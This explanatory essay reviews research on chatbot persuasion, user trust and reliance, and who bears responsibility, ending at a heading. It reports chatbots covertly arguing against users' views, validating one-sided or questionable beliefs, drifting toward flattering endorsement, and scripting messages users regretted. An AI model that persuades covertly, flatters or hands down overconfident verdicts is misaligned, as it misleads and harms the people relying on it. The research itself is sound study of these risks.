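# How users take part in chatbot persuasion, and who is responsible for the results

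## What chatbot persuasion is and who takes part in it

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People ask chatbots for code and translations, and also for help judging a quarrel, a symptom or a political candidate. When the answer changes what someone believes or prefers, the chatbot has persuaded that person. Much of the research on chatbot persuasion grew out of a fear that companies or campaigns would use chatbots to push views on people who had not asked for them. In everyday use, however, people often ask for an answer, accept it and act on it, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for the results.

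A person having relationship problems might describe a quarrel with their partner to a chatbot and ask whether the partner is manipulative. The chatbot says yes. The person then asks for a message to send, gets a confrontational one, sends it unchanged, and regrets it.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives nearly this example in its analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In one group of about 50 similar real conversations, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, relatives and ex-partners. Many returned to the chat to say they regretted it, and some wrote "it wasn't me". Such cases are rare. A Claude model graded the conversations for Anthropic and rated about 1 in 6,000 as having severe potential to lead someone to act against their own values, and about 1 in 50 as having mild potential. These figures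 count conversations that looked risky, because Anthropic usually couldn't see what the person did after the chat.

### User, designer and deployer

The user in this example chose the topic, gave one side of the story, asked for a verdict, treated it as settled and asked for a draft that built on it. All of this is participation. Participation is what a user does to bring about or strengthen a chatbot's influence, by asking for it, accepting it, building on it or rewarding it.

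The designer is the organisation that builds and trains the model, and it does this work months before the conversation. It first trains a model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so the designer trains it further in a second stage called post-training. In this stage, the designer shows the model example conversations and collects ratings from people who read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The designer uses many such comparisons to train a separate "reward model" that predicts people's preferences, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Most raters are paid workers, though companies may also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ordinary users. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace the rater, and for some other tasks a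 second AI model judges the answers. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a stranger's partner is manipulative, and raters judge which answer reads better without knowing how the quarrel turned out a week later.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the model in front of users. It writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see, and decides on features such as memory of past chats. The deployer and the designer are often one company, as when OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own models, but they can also be separate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe a chatbot service they built for an experiment at Columbia and Yale, using models trained by DeepSeek and Anthropic. The researchers were the deployer, and for some users they instructed the model to argue quietly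 against the user's own view of one economic policy.

A deployer can also influence answers without meaning to persuade anyone. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 American users who asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions with memory on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). The tilt was slight, and ChatGPT almost never recommended a vote outright, but the tilt came from a product setting. If the user in the example had complained about their partner in earlier chats, a chatbot with memory might similarly lean toward their side, though the study did not test personal advice.

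### Persuasion and reliance

Persuasion is a change that communication brings about in what someone believes or prefers. Reliance is acting on a chatbot's output, whatever one thinks of it. The user in the example is persuaded that their partner is manipulative, and relies on the chatbot by sending the message. Either can also happen without the other. A user who had made up their mind about the partner long ago, and only wanted help with the wording, would rely on the chatbot without being persuaded of much. If the chatbot convinced the user but they never raised the matter with their partner, that would be persuasion without reliance.

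Persuasion and reliance can also change separately in experiments. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city that faced flooding, and about an expert recommendation to set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and answered both questions again. The drop in confidence measured persuasion, and a switch from approving to rejecting measured reliance. The researchers varied the assistant's style. A warm tone on its own made the drop in confidence about 7 points smaller, and so did explanations tailored to the participant's job or hobbies. Neither made a detectable difference to decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who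 had first approved the budget later rejected it.

That last figure is hard to interpret because every participant talked to an assistant, so nobody can say how many would have switched simply because they were asked twice. The decision also had no consequences for them. The experiment does support the narrower point that a change in style can shift people's confidence without changing their choices much.

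Larger experiments that measured real actions support the same conclusion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to get them to sign a real petition, while others discussed a neutral topic with a chatbot. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The researchers found no sign that the chatbot versions that most changed opinions of the petition also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second.

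With so few versions to compare, a correlation near zero is weak evidence by itself, especially as all eight strategies in the second study raised signing by similar amounts. Two further results make the separation between changing opinions and getting signatures more convincing. Instructing the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. Opinions also shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. The chatbot helped this second group act on a view they already held, much as a ready-made draft helps a user who is already angry.

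### How strongly chatbots persuade

Most of the numbers on chatbot persuasion come from politics, where researchers have long experience measuring opinion. They usually ask people how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have some of them talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and ask again. An effect of 10 percentage points means that those who talked to the chatbot ended up, on average, 10 points closer to its side than a control group did.

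The largest of the early experiments is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Yazan and colleagues put its sample at 77,000 participants. In their petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite it among the experiments that found effects on attitudes of 10 points or more, and they attribute those effects largely to the number of factual claims the chatbots made in conversation.

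People's views of candidates seem harder to change than their views of policies. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for one side or the other before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports one result, a shift of 3.9 points toward Harris among likely Trump voters after about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot.

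How large these effects are depends on how persuasive a person would have been in the chatbot's place. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of its studies, ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points relative to a control conversation. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved theirs by 8.3 points, after paid preparation and with cash prizes on offer. AI systems beat the ordinary people by 8.2 points and the debaters by 4.6, so the AI effect was about 13 points. Speed and volume seem to explain the lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its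 advantage over debaters they had coached disappeared.

All of these experiments put people into a persuasive conversation and measured what came out. The economist Karthik Tadepalli's question was whether that happens outside the laboratory, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, answered that there was no evidence of it. A week later Velez and colleagues published the most direct test so far. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject. The researchers counted how many people in each group would back a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of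 quiet argument shifted that share by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. One open conversation shifted it by 21. (These are shares of people, so they do not compare directly with points on an agreement scale.)

The overall effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it. But the effect was small even among users who did see it, probably because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a whole conversation.

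The experiments establish that a few minutes of sustained conversation on one subject can change minds. This is uncomfortable for the person with the difficult partner, because a chatbot has little effect when it gets few openings, and a user who wants advice willingly supplies the opening, stays on the subject and asks for more. The experiments don't establish that asking is what makes persuasion work, since the researchers assigned people to the open conversation rather than letting them choose it. Nor did any of the experiments measure opinions about a partner, where the user knows far more than the chatbot and cares far more about the answer.

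### Four senses of "responsible"

Calling someone responsible for the message can mean four different things, and much disagreement about chatbots comes from people switching between these meanings.

Saying that someone is responsible for a result can mean that they helped to cause it. A rough test is to take one factor away and ask whether the message would still have been sent. Without the user's request, there would have been no draft. If the chatbot had not said yes, the user might have waited before sending it. The draft might have been milder if the designer had trained the model to ask how the partner saw the quarrel, or if the deployer had told it to avoid verdicts on people who are not in the conversation. So the user, designer and deployer can all be causes. Their contributions are not shares of a fixed total, so showing that the designer contributed does not make the user's contribution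 smaller. Persuasion experiments bear only on this sense of responsibility. A randomised comparison can show that a conversation moved people by 10 points, but not whether anyone deserves blame for it.

Moral responsibility means being open to blame, and philosophers usually take it to require some control over the thing and some knowledge of it. The user had control, since nobody else could send the message. They also knew things the chatbot didn't, about their partner and about whatever they had left out of the story. It counts in their favour that they were upset and that the chatbot's confident answer gave them little hint of how weak its basis was. If the chatbot manipulated them, in the sense of bypassing their judgement, that would count in their favour too. The designer knew nothing about this couple and had no say over this message. But it did control the training, and Anthropic's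 analysis shows that a company can find out how often its chatbot gives verdicts and scripts of this kind. Any blame the designer bears is for how it handles thousands of such conversations, rather than for one cruel message.

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. In the example, probably nobody is liable. Hurting a partner's feelings is not normally a legal wrong, and courts do not usually compensate people for messages they regret sending. But if the message contained a threat, or if the user sent a false accusation to the partner's employer, the user could face a claim, and a court might then have to consider whether the company that supplied the words should pay as well. Someone can therefore be plainly to blame without being liable. Some laws also impose liability without blame, by making a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if nobody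 proves it was careless.

The remaining sense of responsibility is a duty to prevent the next such message, which can fall on someone who did nothing wrong the first time. A designer that could not have foreseen the problem has a reason to act once it has the data. A deployer may be well placed to act because it can change a system prompt in an afternoon, and the user can wait an hour before sending the message. Anthropic concludes that changes to the model are unlikely to be enough, and that users also need to learn to recognise when they are handing over a judgement. That is plausible on its evidence, since users did so much of the asking. The conclusion is also convenient for the company, because it leaves part of the work to its customers.

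## Why people trust a chatbot and act on what it says

Recognising that they are handing over a judgement helps users only if they can also tell whether doing so is sensible, and often they can't be sure. The person with the difficult partner can't inspect how the model reached its verdict, and probably can't easily check the verdict either, or they would not have needed to ask for it, so they have to decide how far to trust the chatbot.

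The usual account of this kind of trust predates chatbots and comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". In their account, people form beliefs about a system from using it and from its reputation. These beliefs shape how much they trust it, trust shapes whether they intend to use it, and that intention leads them to rely on it if circumstances allow. Someone can trust a machine and still not rely on it, because they have no time to switch it on or are more confident in their own skill. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't determine it, and its influence is greatest when a system is too complicated for the user to understand fully.

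Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system too much and didn't step in when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See also ask whether a person's trust changes noticeably when the system gets better or worse, and whether the person trusts particular functions rather than the system as a whole. This second question matters a lot for chatbots because one product answers every kind of question, and a user who is right to accept its French verb endings without checking might be wrong to accept its opinion of their partner.

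### Weight of advice

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. They can measure reliance more directly, by asking for an answer, showing some advice, and asking again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person then covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a journey takes 40 minutes, a chatbot says 60, and they settle on 55. They moved 15 of the 20 minutes towards the chatbot's answer, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they overshot it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who starts at 58, hears 60 and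 ends at 55 gets a weight of −1.5 for a change of three minutes.

A high weight can help or hurt. If the journey takes 60 minutes, moving from 40 to 55 cut the person's error from 20 minutes to 5. If it takes 40, their first answer was right and the move added an error of 15 minutes. Over many questions, the best weight depends on how accurate the person and the advice are. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses the weight to work out how precise the person treats the advice as being, relative to their own first answer. Precision here is the inverse of the variance of the errors, and the ratio is the weight divided by one minus the weight. A weight of 0.75 gives 0.75/0.25, so the person treats the advice as three times as precise as their first answer.

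Whether the advice deserves a weight of 0.75 depends on how accurate it is compared with the person's own judgment. If neither source leans consistently high or low, and their errors are unrelated, 0.75 is ideal when the typical error of the advice is about 58% as large as the person's own. If the two are equally accurate, the ideal weight is 0.5, so 0.75 is overreliance. If the advice is far more accurate than in the first case, 0.75 is too low.

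### How trust helped and hindered dermatologists

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 223 dermatologists 24 sets of images of skin lesions. The doctors rated each lesion on a slider from benign to malignant, saw where an AI system had placed it, and could then change their rating. The researchers told them that the system was 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 cases. The system classified images rather than conversing, but the doctors faced the same choice as a chatbot user who already has an opinion.

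The doctors barely changed their answers, with an average weight of advice of about 0.1. Their accuracy went from roughly 64% to 65%, although copying the system every time would have given them 79%. When a doctor was wrong at first and the system was right, the doctor ended up right in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384). When the doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 86% (487 of 569). The scoring may explain part of this resistance, because the researchers counted positions near the middle of the slider as wrong. A doctor could therefore move some way toward correct advice and still be marked wrong.

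Doctors who reported more trust in the system were better at accepting its correct advice and worse at rejecting its wrong advice. They were more willing to follow the system but no better at telling good advice from bad. The link was modest, with trust accounting for about 6% of the variation in weight of advice, or how far the doctors changed their answers toward the system's. The doctors rated their trust after the task, so their experience of the system may have shaped the ratings.

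More trust would probably have helped this group, since the system was right almost four times as often as it was wrong. More trust in a system that was usually wrong would have done harm. Asking whether people trust AI too much is therefore useful only when the question is about a particular system and task.

### What makes people trust a chatbot

Chatbots write fluently on almost any subject, and people tend to take fluency as a sign of competence. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) lists fluency first among the causes of trust. An experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests how large the advantage is. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after discussing it with ChatGPT, with another participant, or with nobody. ChatGPT wrote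 an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 65. Participants rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than the human advisers by 0.92 standard deviations, a large difference.

However, they did not act on it. People who had talked to ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, those with a human adviser gave £28.30, and those with no adviser gave £30.40. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a real effect of a few pounds. The experiment also can't show that fluency produced the trust, because ChatGPT offered more facts than human advisers, gave reasons more often, and endorsed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

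The evidence on confident wording is a little more direct. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues with a search engine built on a language model. When the search engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure", users trusted it less and agreed with its answers less. The experiment used medical questions and included some incorrect answers, according to a table in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). Because hedging can also lead users to reject correct answers, it improves calibration only if the chatbot hedges more on the answers it gets wrong.

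Warmth may not make people trust a chatbot more. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants noticed the warm assistant's praise and emojis and the tailored assistant's references to their background, but neither feature made them trust the assistant more. They rated the version with neither feature most competent, at 5.09 out of 7 against 4.79 to 4.87 for the others, though that gap could be chance. The plain tone may already have been friendly enough, since participants rated even the neutral assistants slightly above the midpoint of the warmth scale.

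Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to people can change what they do. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of who the participant was. For half of the participants, it connected its arguments to their circumstances, such as income, age and values. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their changes tended to be toward the chatbot's ranking. They said they felt more influenced than the others did, but they did not rate the chatbot as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. Matching the chatbot's style to a participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

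The results may differ from those of the flood-barrier experiment because a person's income and age have some bearing on which investment suits them, while their hobbies are irrelevant to choosing a flood barrier. Rahman and colleagues chose stocks that were about equally good, so nobody made a demonstrably worse choice by listening to the chatbot. Still, participants were responding to arguments tailored to them, even though the ranking those arguments supported had nothing to do with them. A company that tracked only its chatbot's ratings would have missed this, because the ratings hardly changed.

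People also differ in what they think a chatbot is. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of ten states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to feeling, such as happiness and fear. On a 100-point scale, the ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for feeling. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing advice they believed came from ChatGPT. The researchers had actually taken the advice from earlier participants. When it contradicted their answer, people switched 58% of the time.

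People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often, and those who attributed more feeling to it switched slightly less. People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT was conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't switch more often (−0.10). The survey measured existing beliefs, so it can't show that raising someone's opinion of ChatGPT's intelligence would make them follow its advice. The questions were also about population sizes, an unemotional subject. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that apparent feeling could matter more when someone asks about a relationship, as in the case of the person with the difficult partner.

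Switching answers made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it, because the advice was only about as accurate as the participants (62.5%). Participants who got better advice were no more willing to take it, presumably because nobody told them which answers were right.

### The effort of checking and cognitive surrender

Checking an answer can take much longer than accepting it, and the ease of accepting may also hide the need to check. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people stop and look again. This fits an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), in which people shown AI advice were less willing to admit that they did not know, even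 when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. Fluency may explain this result, but people may also have trusted the advice or felt that committing to an answer was less risky once one was available. The advice was also almost always wrong, unlike in ordinary use.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme case "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of the work, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the result.

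The researchers tested the idea with seven short puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer about half of the puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to the others.

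People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. Access also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

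The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is good evidence that the wrong answers misled people, but weaker evidence that they stopped thinking. Across the three studies, Shaw and Nave classify 73% of the cases in which someone consulted a wrong chatbot as surrender, only because the person gave its answer. Some of those people may have worked on the puzzle and made the same mistake, since the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people commonly reach by themselves. Others may have read the explanation and found it convincing. Participants also had no warning that the researchers had rigged the chatbot, and many would have known ChatGPT as fairly reliable.

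A time limit did not make people surrender to the chatbot more often, although it should have if the effort of checking drives surrender. In the second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72% against 75%), and they did not consult the chatbot more. People short of time could still doubt the chatbot, but they had too little time to find the right answer. Across the three studies, when they consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than usual.

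The third study gave some of its 450 participants a reason to check. They earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This more than doubled how often people rejected wrong advice, from 20% to 42%, while they followed correct advice slightly more often than before. So they became more selective, rather than more suspicious of everything. Payment and feedback came together, and the study can't show which of them did the work. Accuracy improved across the board:

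| Share of puzzles solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| All puzzles with the chatbot available | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Even so, people in the paid group followed more than half of the wrong advice they asked for. Wrong advice also cost them more, in one sense. It left them 19 points below what they could do without the chatbot, compared with 12 points in the unpaid group, because motivated people had more ability to lose. And they had a kind of help that is rare outside a laboratory. No message appears after a quarrel to report that the chatbot's reading of it was incorrect. (These were also single sessions, and months of use could make people either warier or more careless.)

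### The chatbot as a salesperson

Gulati and Oliver propose that people think of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople for the company that deploys them, rather than as assistants. A good salesperson listens, adapts to the customer and speaks with assurance, and customers respond with trust that the product may not deserve. Gulati and Oliver argue that chatbots behave the same way, and that their goals come from the deployer and rarely match the user's well-being. They point to plans for advertising in ChatGPT as a sign of where this is going. Their paper presents no new data, but other people's experiments bear on its argument.

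Some of the evidence fits the comparison with a salesperson well. Rahman and colleagues' chatbot behaved much like one. It had a ranking to promote and fitted its pitch to each user's circumstances, and users moved toward that ranking without thinking any better of it. The evidence on charm fits less well. Warmth alone made the flood-barrier assistant less persuasive, and people who saw more feeling in ChatGPT took its advice slightly less.

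The comparison also assumes that the chatbot pursues a goal against the user's interests, and whether it does depends on the deployer. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues gave ChatGPT no target. When asked directly how to split the money, the same model gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average when it named a figure, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It had drifted toward what the person was inclined to do. A salesperson might flatter a customer in the same way, but would do it to close a sale.

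The proposal is most useful as a reminder to ask what a chatbot is for. Lee and See hold that trust should rest on a system's purpose as well as on how it works and how well it performs, but users have few ways to find out a chatbot's purpose. A user who asks for a mattress recommendation has good reason to ask whether the deployer earns money from the answer. But if users treated all chatbots with the suspicion they reserve for salespeople, they would reject a lot of good advice. The dermatologists, for example, gave too little weight to a system that had nothing to sell them and was right more often than they were.

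### When reliance is reasonable

A person who defers to a more accurate source is not making a mistake, even when that source turns out to be wrong. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". In the unpaid group of their third study, people solved 42.4% of the puzzles without the chatbot and 49.6% with it available. The chatbot was wrong half the time but still helped, because these unmotivated people were wrong more often than that on their own. It was equally accurate for the paid group, but they were better at solving the puzzles without it. They solved 64.2% without the chatbot and 63.3% with it, so it did not help them, and following it blindly would have lowered their score.

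So the user has to compare the chatbot's accuracy on the question at hand with their own, and people are not very good at judging either. The dermatologists knew how accurate their system was and still gave it little weight, perhaps because they overestimated themselves. Deferring is also less safe when the chatbot lacks relevant information. A chatbot that is better than the user on average can be worse on a question where the user knows facts they haven't shared, and a sensible user will then overrule it.

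People have some reason to take a chatbot's general advice on everyday personal problems seriously. In the two studies of *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), with 210 participants in all, experts compared language models' answers with the most popular human answers on the forum site Reddit, and ranked the models' answers higher overall and for effectiveness. The experts judged the written advice and did not check whether it worked in practice. The person with the difficult partner could reasonably rely on a chatbot for ideas about how to raise a sore subject, because it can draw on many other people's accounts of their arguments. They have much less reason to defer to its verdict on the partner, because it has only their side of the story.

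## How users ask for influence and hand over decisions

People ask for that verdict anyway, and many then go further in steps, as the person with the difficult partner did. When users ask for a verdict, they give the chatbot a chance to change a belief. When they delegate the choice, they also let it decide what matters most, such as protecting oneself or repairing the relationship. If they accept the draft without revising it, they give up their last chance to catch a mistake. The process starts again when they return for the next instruction, such as how to answer the partner's reply.

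Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations to measure how often people do this, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write nearly every message they sent to a romantic interest, across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude also told them when to send each one.

### Deference and disempowerment

Letting someone else decide is often sensible, and Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a harm in itself. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A patient who follows a doctor's advice gives up a lot of control, because the doctor both explains the illness and decides which drugs to prescribe. This creates a potential for disempowerment, but actual disempowerment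 depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers to be in their best interest. This is partly why doctors have to study medical ethics.

Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needed it to see the world accurately or live by their values. For example, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go.

The definition is hard to apply because it requires deciding which values are authentically someone's own, and people change their minds in good conversations too. The study's instructions therefore exclude users who think an argument over and come to hold the new view as their own. But a transcript rarely shows whether someone was convinced or just gave in because they were tired, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the degree to which a conversation was the kind that could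 lead to disempowerment.

### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

The study covers 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looks for three kinds of distortion. In the example of the difficult partner, Claude could distort the user's beliefs by confirming that the partner is manipulative. It could distort the user's value judgements by telling them to put self-protection ahead of communication, and their actions by writing a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged.

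Each kind has four levels, from none to severe. For beliefs, letting a minor error pass is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. For value judgements, the scale runs from occasionally asking Claude's opinion to systematically handing over moral judgement. For actions, it runs from asking about something small, such as whether to send a message now, to handing over many decisions in different parts of life. "Severe" describes how much the user handed over rather than how badly things turned out, so one verdict and one regretted message would probably rate as moderate at most.

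Claude models, rather than researchers, read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little relevance, such as coding help, which left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for disempowerment potential. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, which the researchers call "actualised" disempowerment. Finally, Claude wrote short descriptions of what the user and the chatbot had done, and the system grouped similar descriptions.

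To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because random guesses on a four-level scale would come within one level between half and three-quarters of the time.

A larger problem is that severe cases are rare. Opus found severe belief distortion potential in roughly 1,100 of the 110,233 conversations it rated. If it had wrongly given that rating to one in 200 conversations, about half of those 1,100 would be false alarms, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. Some cases were probably missed too, because the first model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

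### How often it happens

The paper gives only some of the rates as numbers. In this table, the actualised rates come from the paper, and the mild, moderate and severe rates come from Anthropic's web page about the study.

| | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 47 |
| Moderate potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 113 |
| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
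| Actualised | 1 in 2,100 | none found | 1 in 5,600 |

Among the kinds of potential distortion, distortion of users' actions is the most common at the mild level and the least common at the severe level. People often ask what to say or do, but few hand over decisions in all areas of their lives.

The paper puts severe belief distortion potential at 0.076% of Claude conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 at this level if its users and answers resembled Claude's. The researchers expect rates to vary a lot between companies, so this figure shows the scale of the issue and isn't an estimate for ChatGPT. It also counts conversations, and one person may have several.

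The actualised rates for beliefs and actions in the table are not comparable, because the researchers used a different test for each. A belief counted as actualised if the user said they now held a false belief or had acted on it. An action counted only if the user took it because of Claude and then expressed regret, or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgement or values. By these tests, about 10% of conversations with moderate or severe belief potential were actualised, and about 2% of those with moderate or severe action potential.

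The test for actions depends partly on luck. Suppose two people each send their partner the same unrevised draft, and one partner apologises while the other moves out. Both people handed over the same decision, but probably only the one whose partner moved out would return to the chat to express regret. Another sender might regret it and never tell Claude. The researchers therefore consider their actualised rates a likely lower bound.

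The test for beliefs has a different weakness because it relied on Claude to judge what was false. That is easy when a user claims to be a time traveller. But when a user says that their spouse is abusive, the model doing the rating has the same one-sided account as the model that gave the advice, so it can detect that the advice was too confident but not whether it was wrong. Some users who received an overconfident verdict were presumably right about their spouse.

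### Subjects and amplifying factors

Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% in the paper, compared with about 5% each for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness. A chart on the web page shows somewhat higher rates, about 9.5%, 6.2% and 5.6% respectively. The difference is unexplained, so the paper's lower figures are more cautious to quote. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounts for about 40% of conversations.

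Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because the instructions exclude purely technical work. A programmer who let Claude make every choice in a program would normally be rated "none". The high rate for relationships is more informative, because it suggests that people often ask for verdicts and scripts in the area where Claude has the least information.

The study also rated four amplifying factors, which are conditions that might make disempowerment more likely without being disempowerment themselves:

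| Factor | What it means | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in distress or crisis, or is isolated | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user has a strong emotional bond with the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user struggles to function without the chatbot | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user places the chatbot above themselves | 1 in 3,900 |

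Conversations rated higher on any of these factors generally had more disempowerment potential, and a larger share of that potential was actualised. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actualisation. These links do not show that the factors cause the harm. The same model rated the factors and the distortions from the same transcript, so an emotionally intense conversation could have scored high on all of them.

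In the study, authority projection means that users say the chatbot's judgement is above their own, for example by telling it that it knows better than they do. Someone who hands over decisions by asking twenty times what to do and following every answer, without saying this, doesn't qualify. Most users in this category treated Claude as a mentor or expert adviser. Others called it "Master", addressed it as a god, or cast it as a parent or husband.

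The measure is also noisy. In the second most common type, users made Claude call *them* master, which is the reverse of authority projection, and the researchers attributed this to classifier error. Severe cases were about twice as common as moderate ones, which would be odd if the scale measured steadily increasing deference. Some of the severe cases seem to have been role-play, and in others "Master" was little more than the user's habitual form of address.

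People can hand over decisions without mentioning authority. According to the web page's figures, moderate or severe action potential was more than twenty times as common as moderate or severe authority projection. A company that looked only for declarations of obedience would therefore miss most of the users who had stopped deciding for themselves.

### What users did

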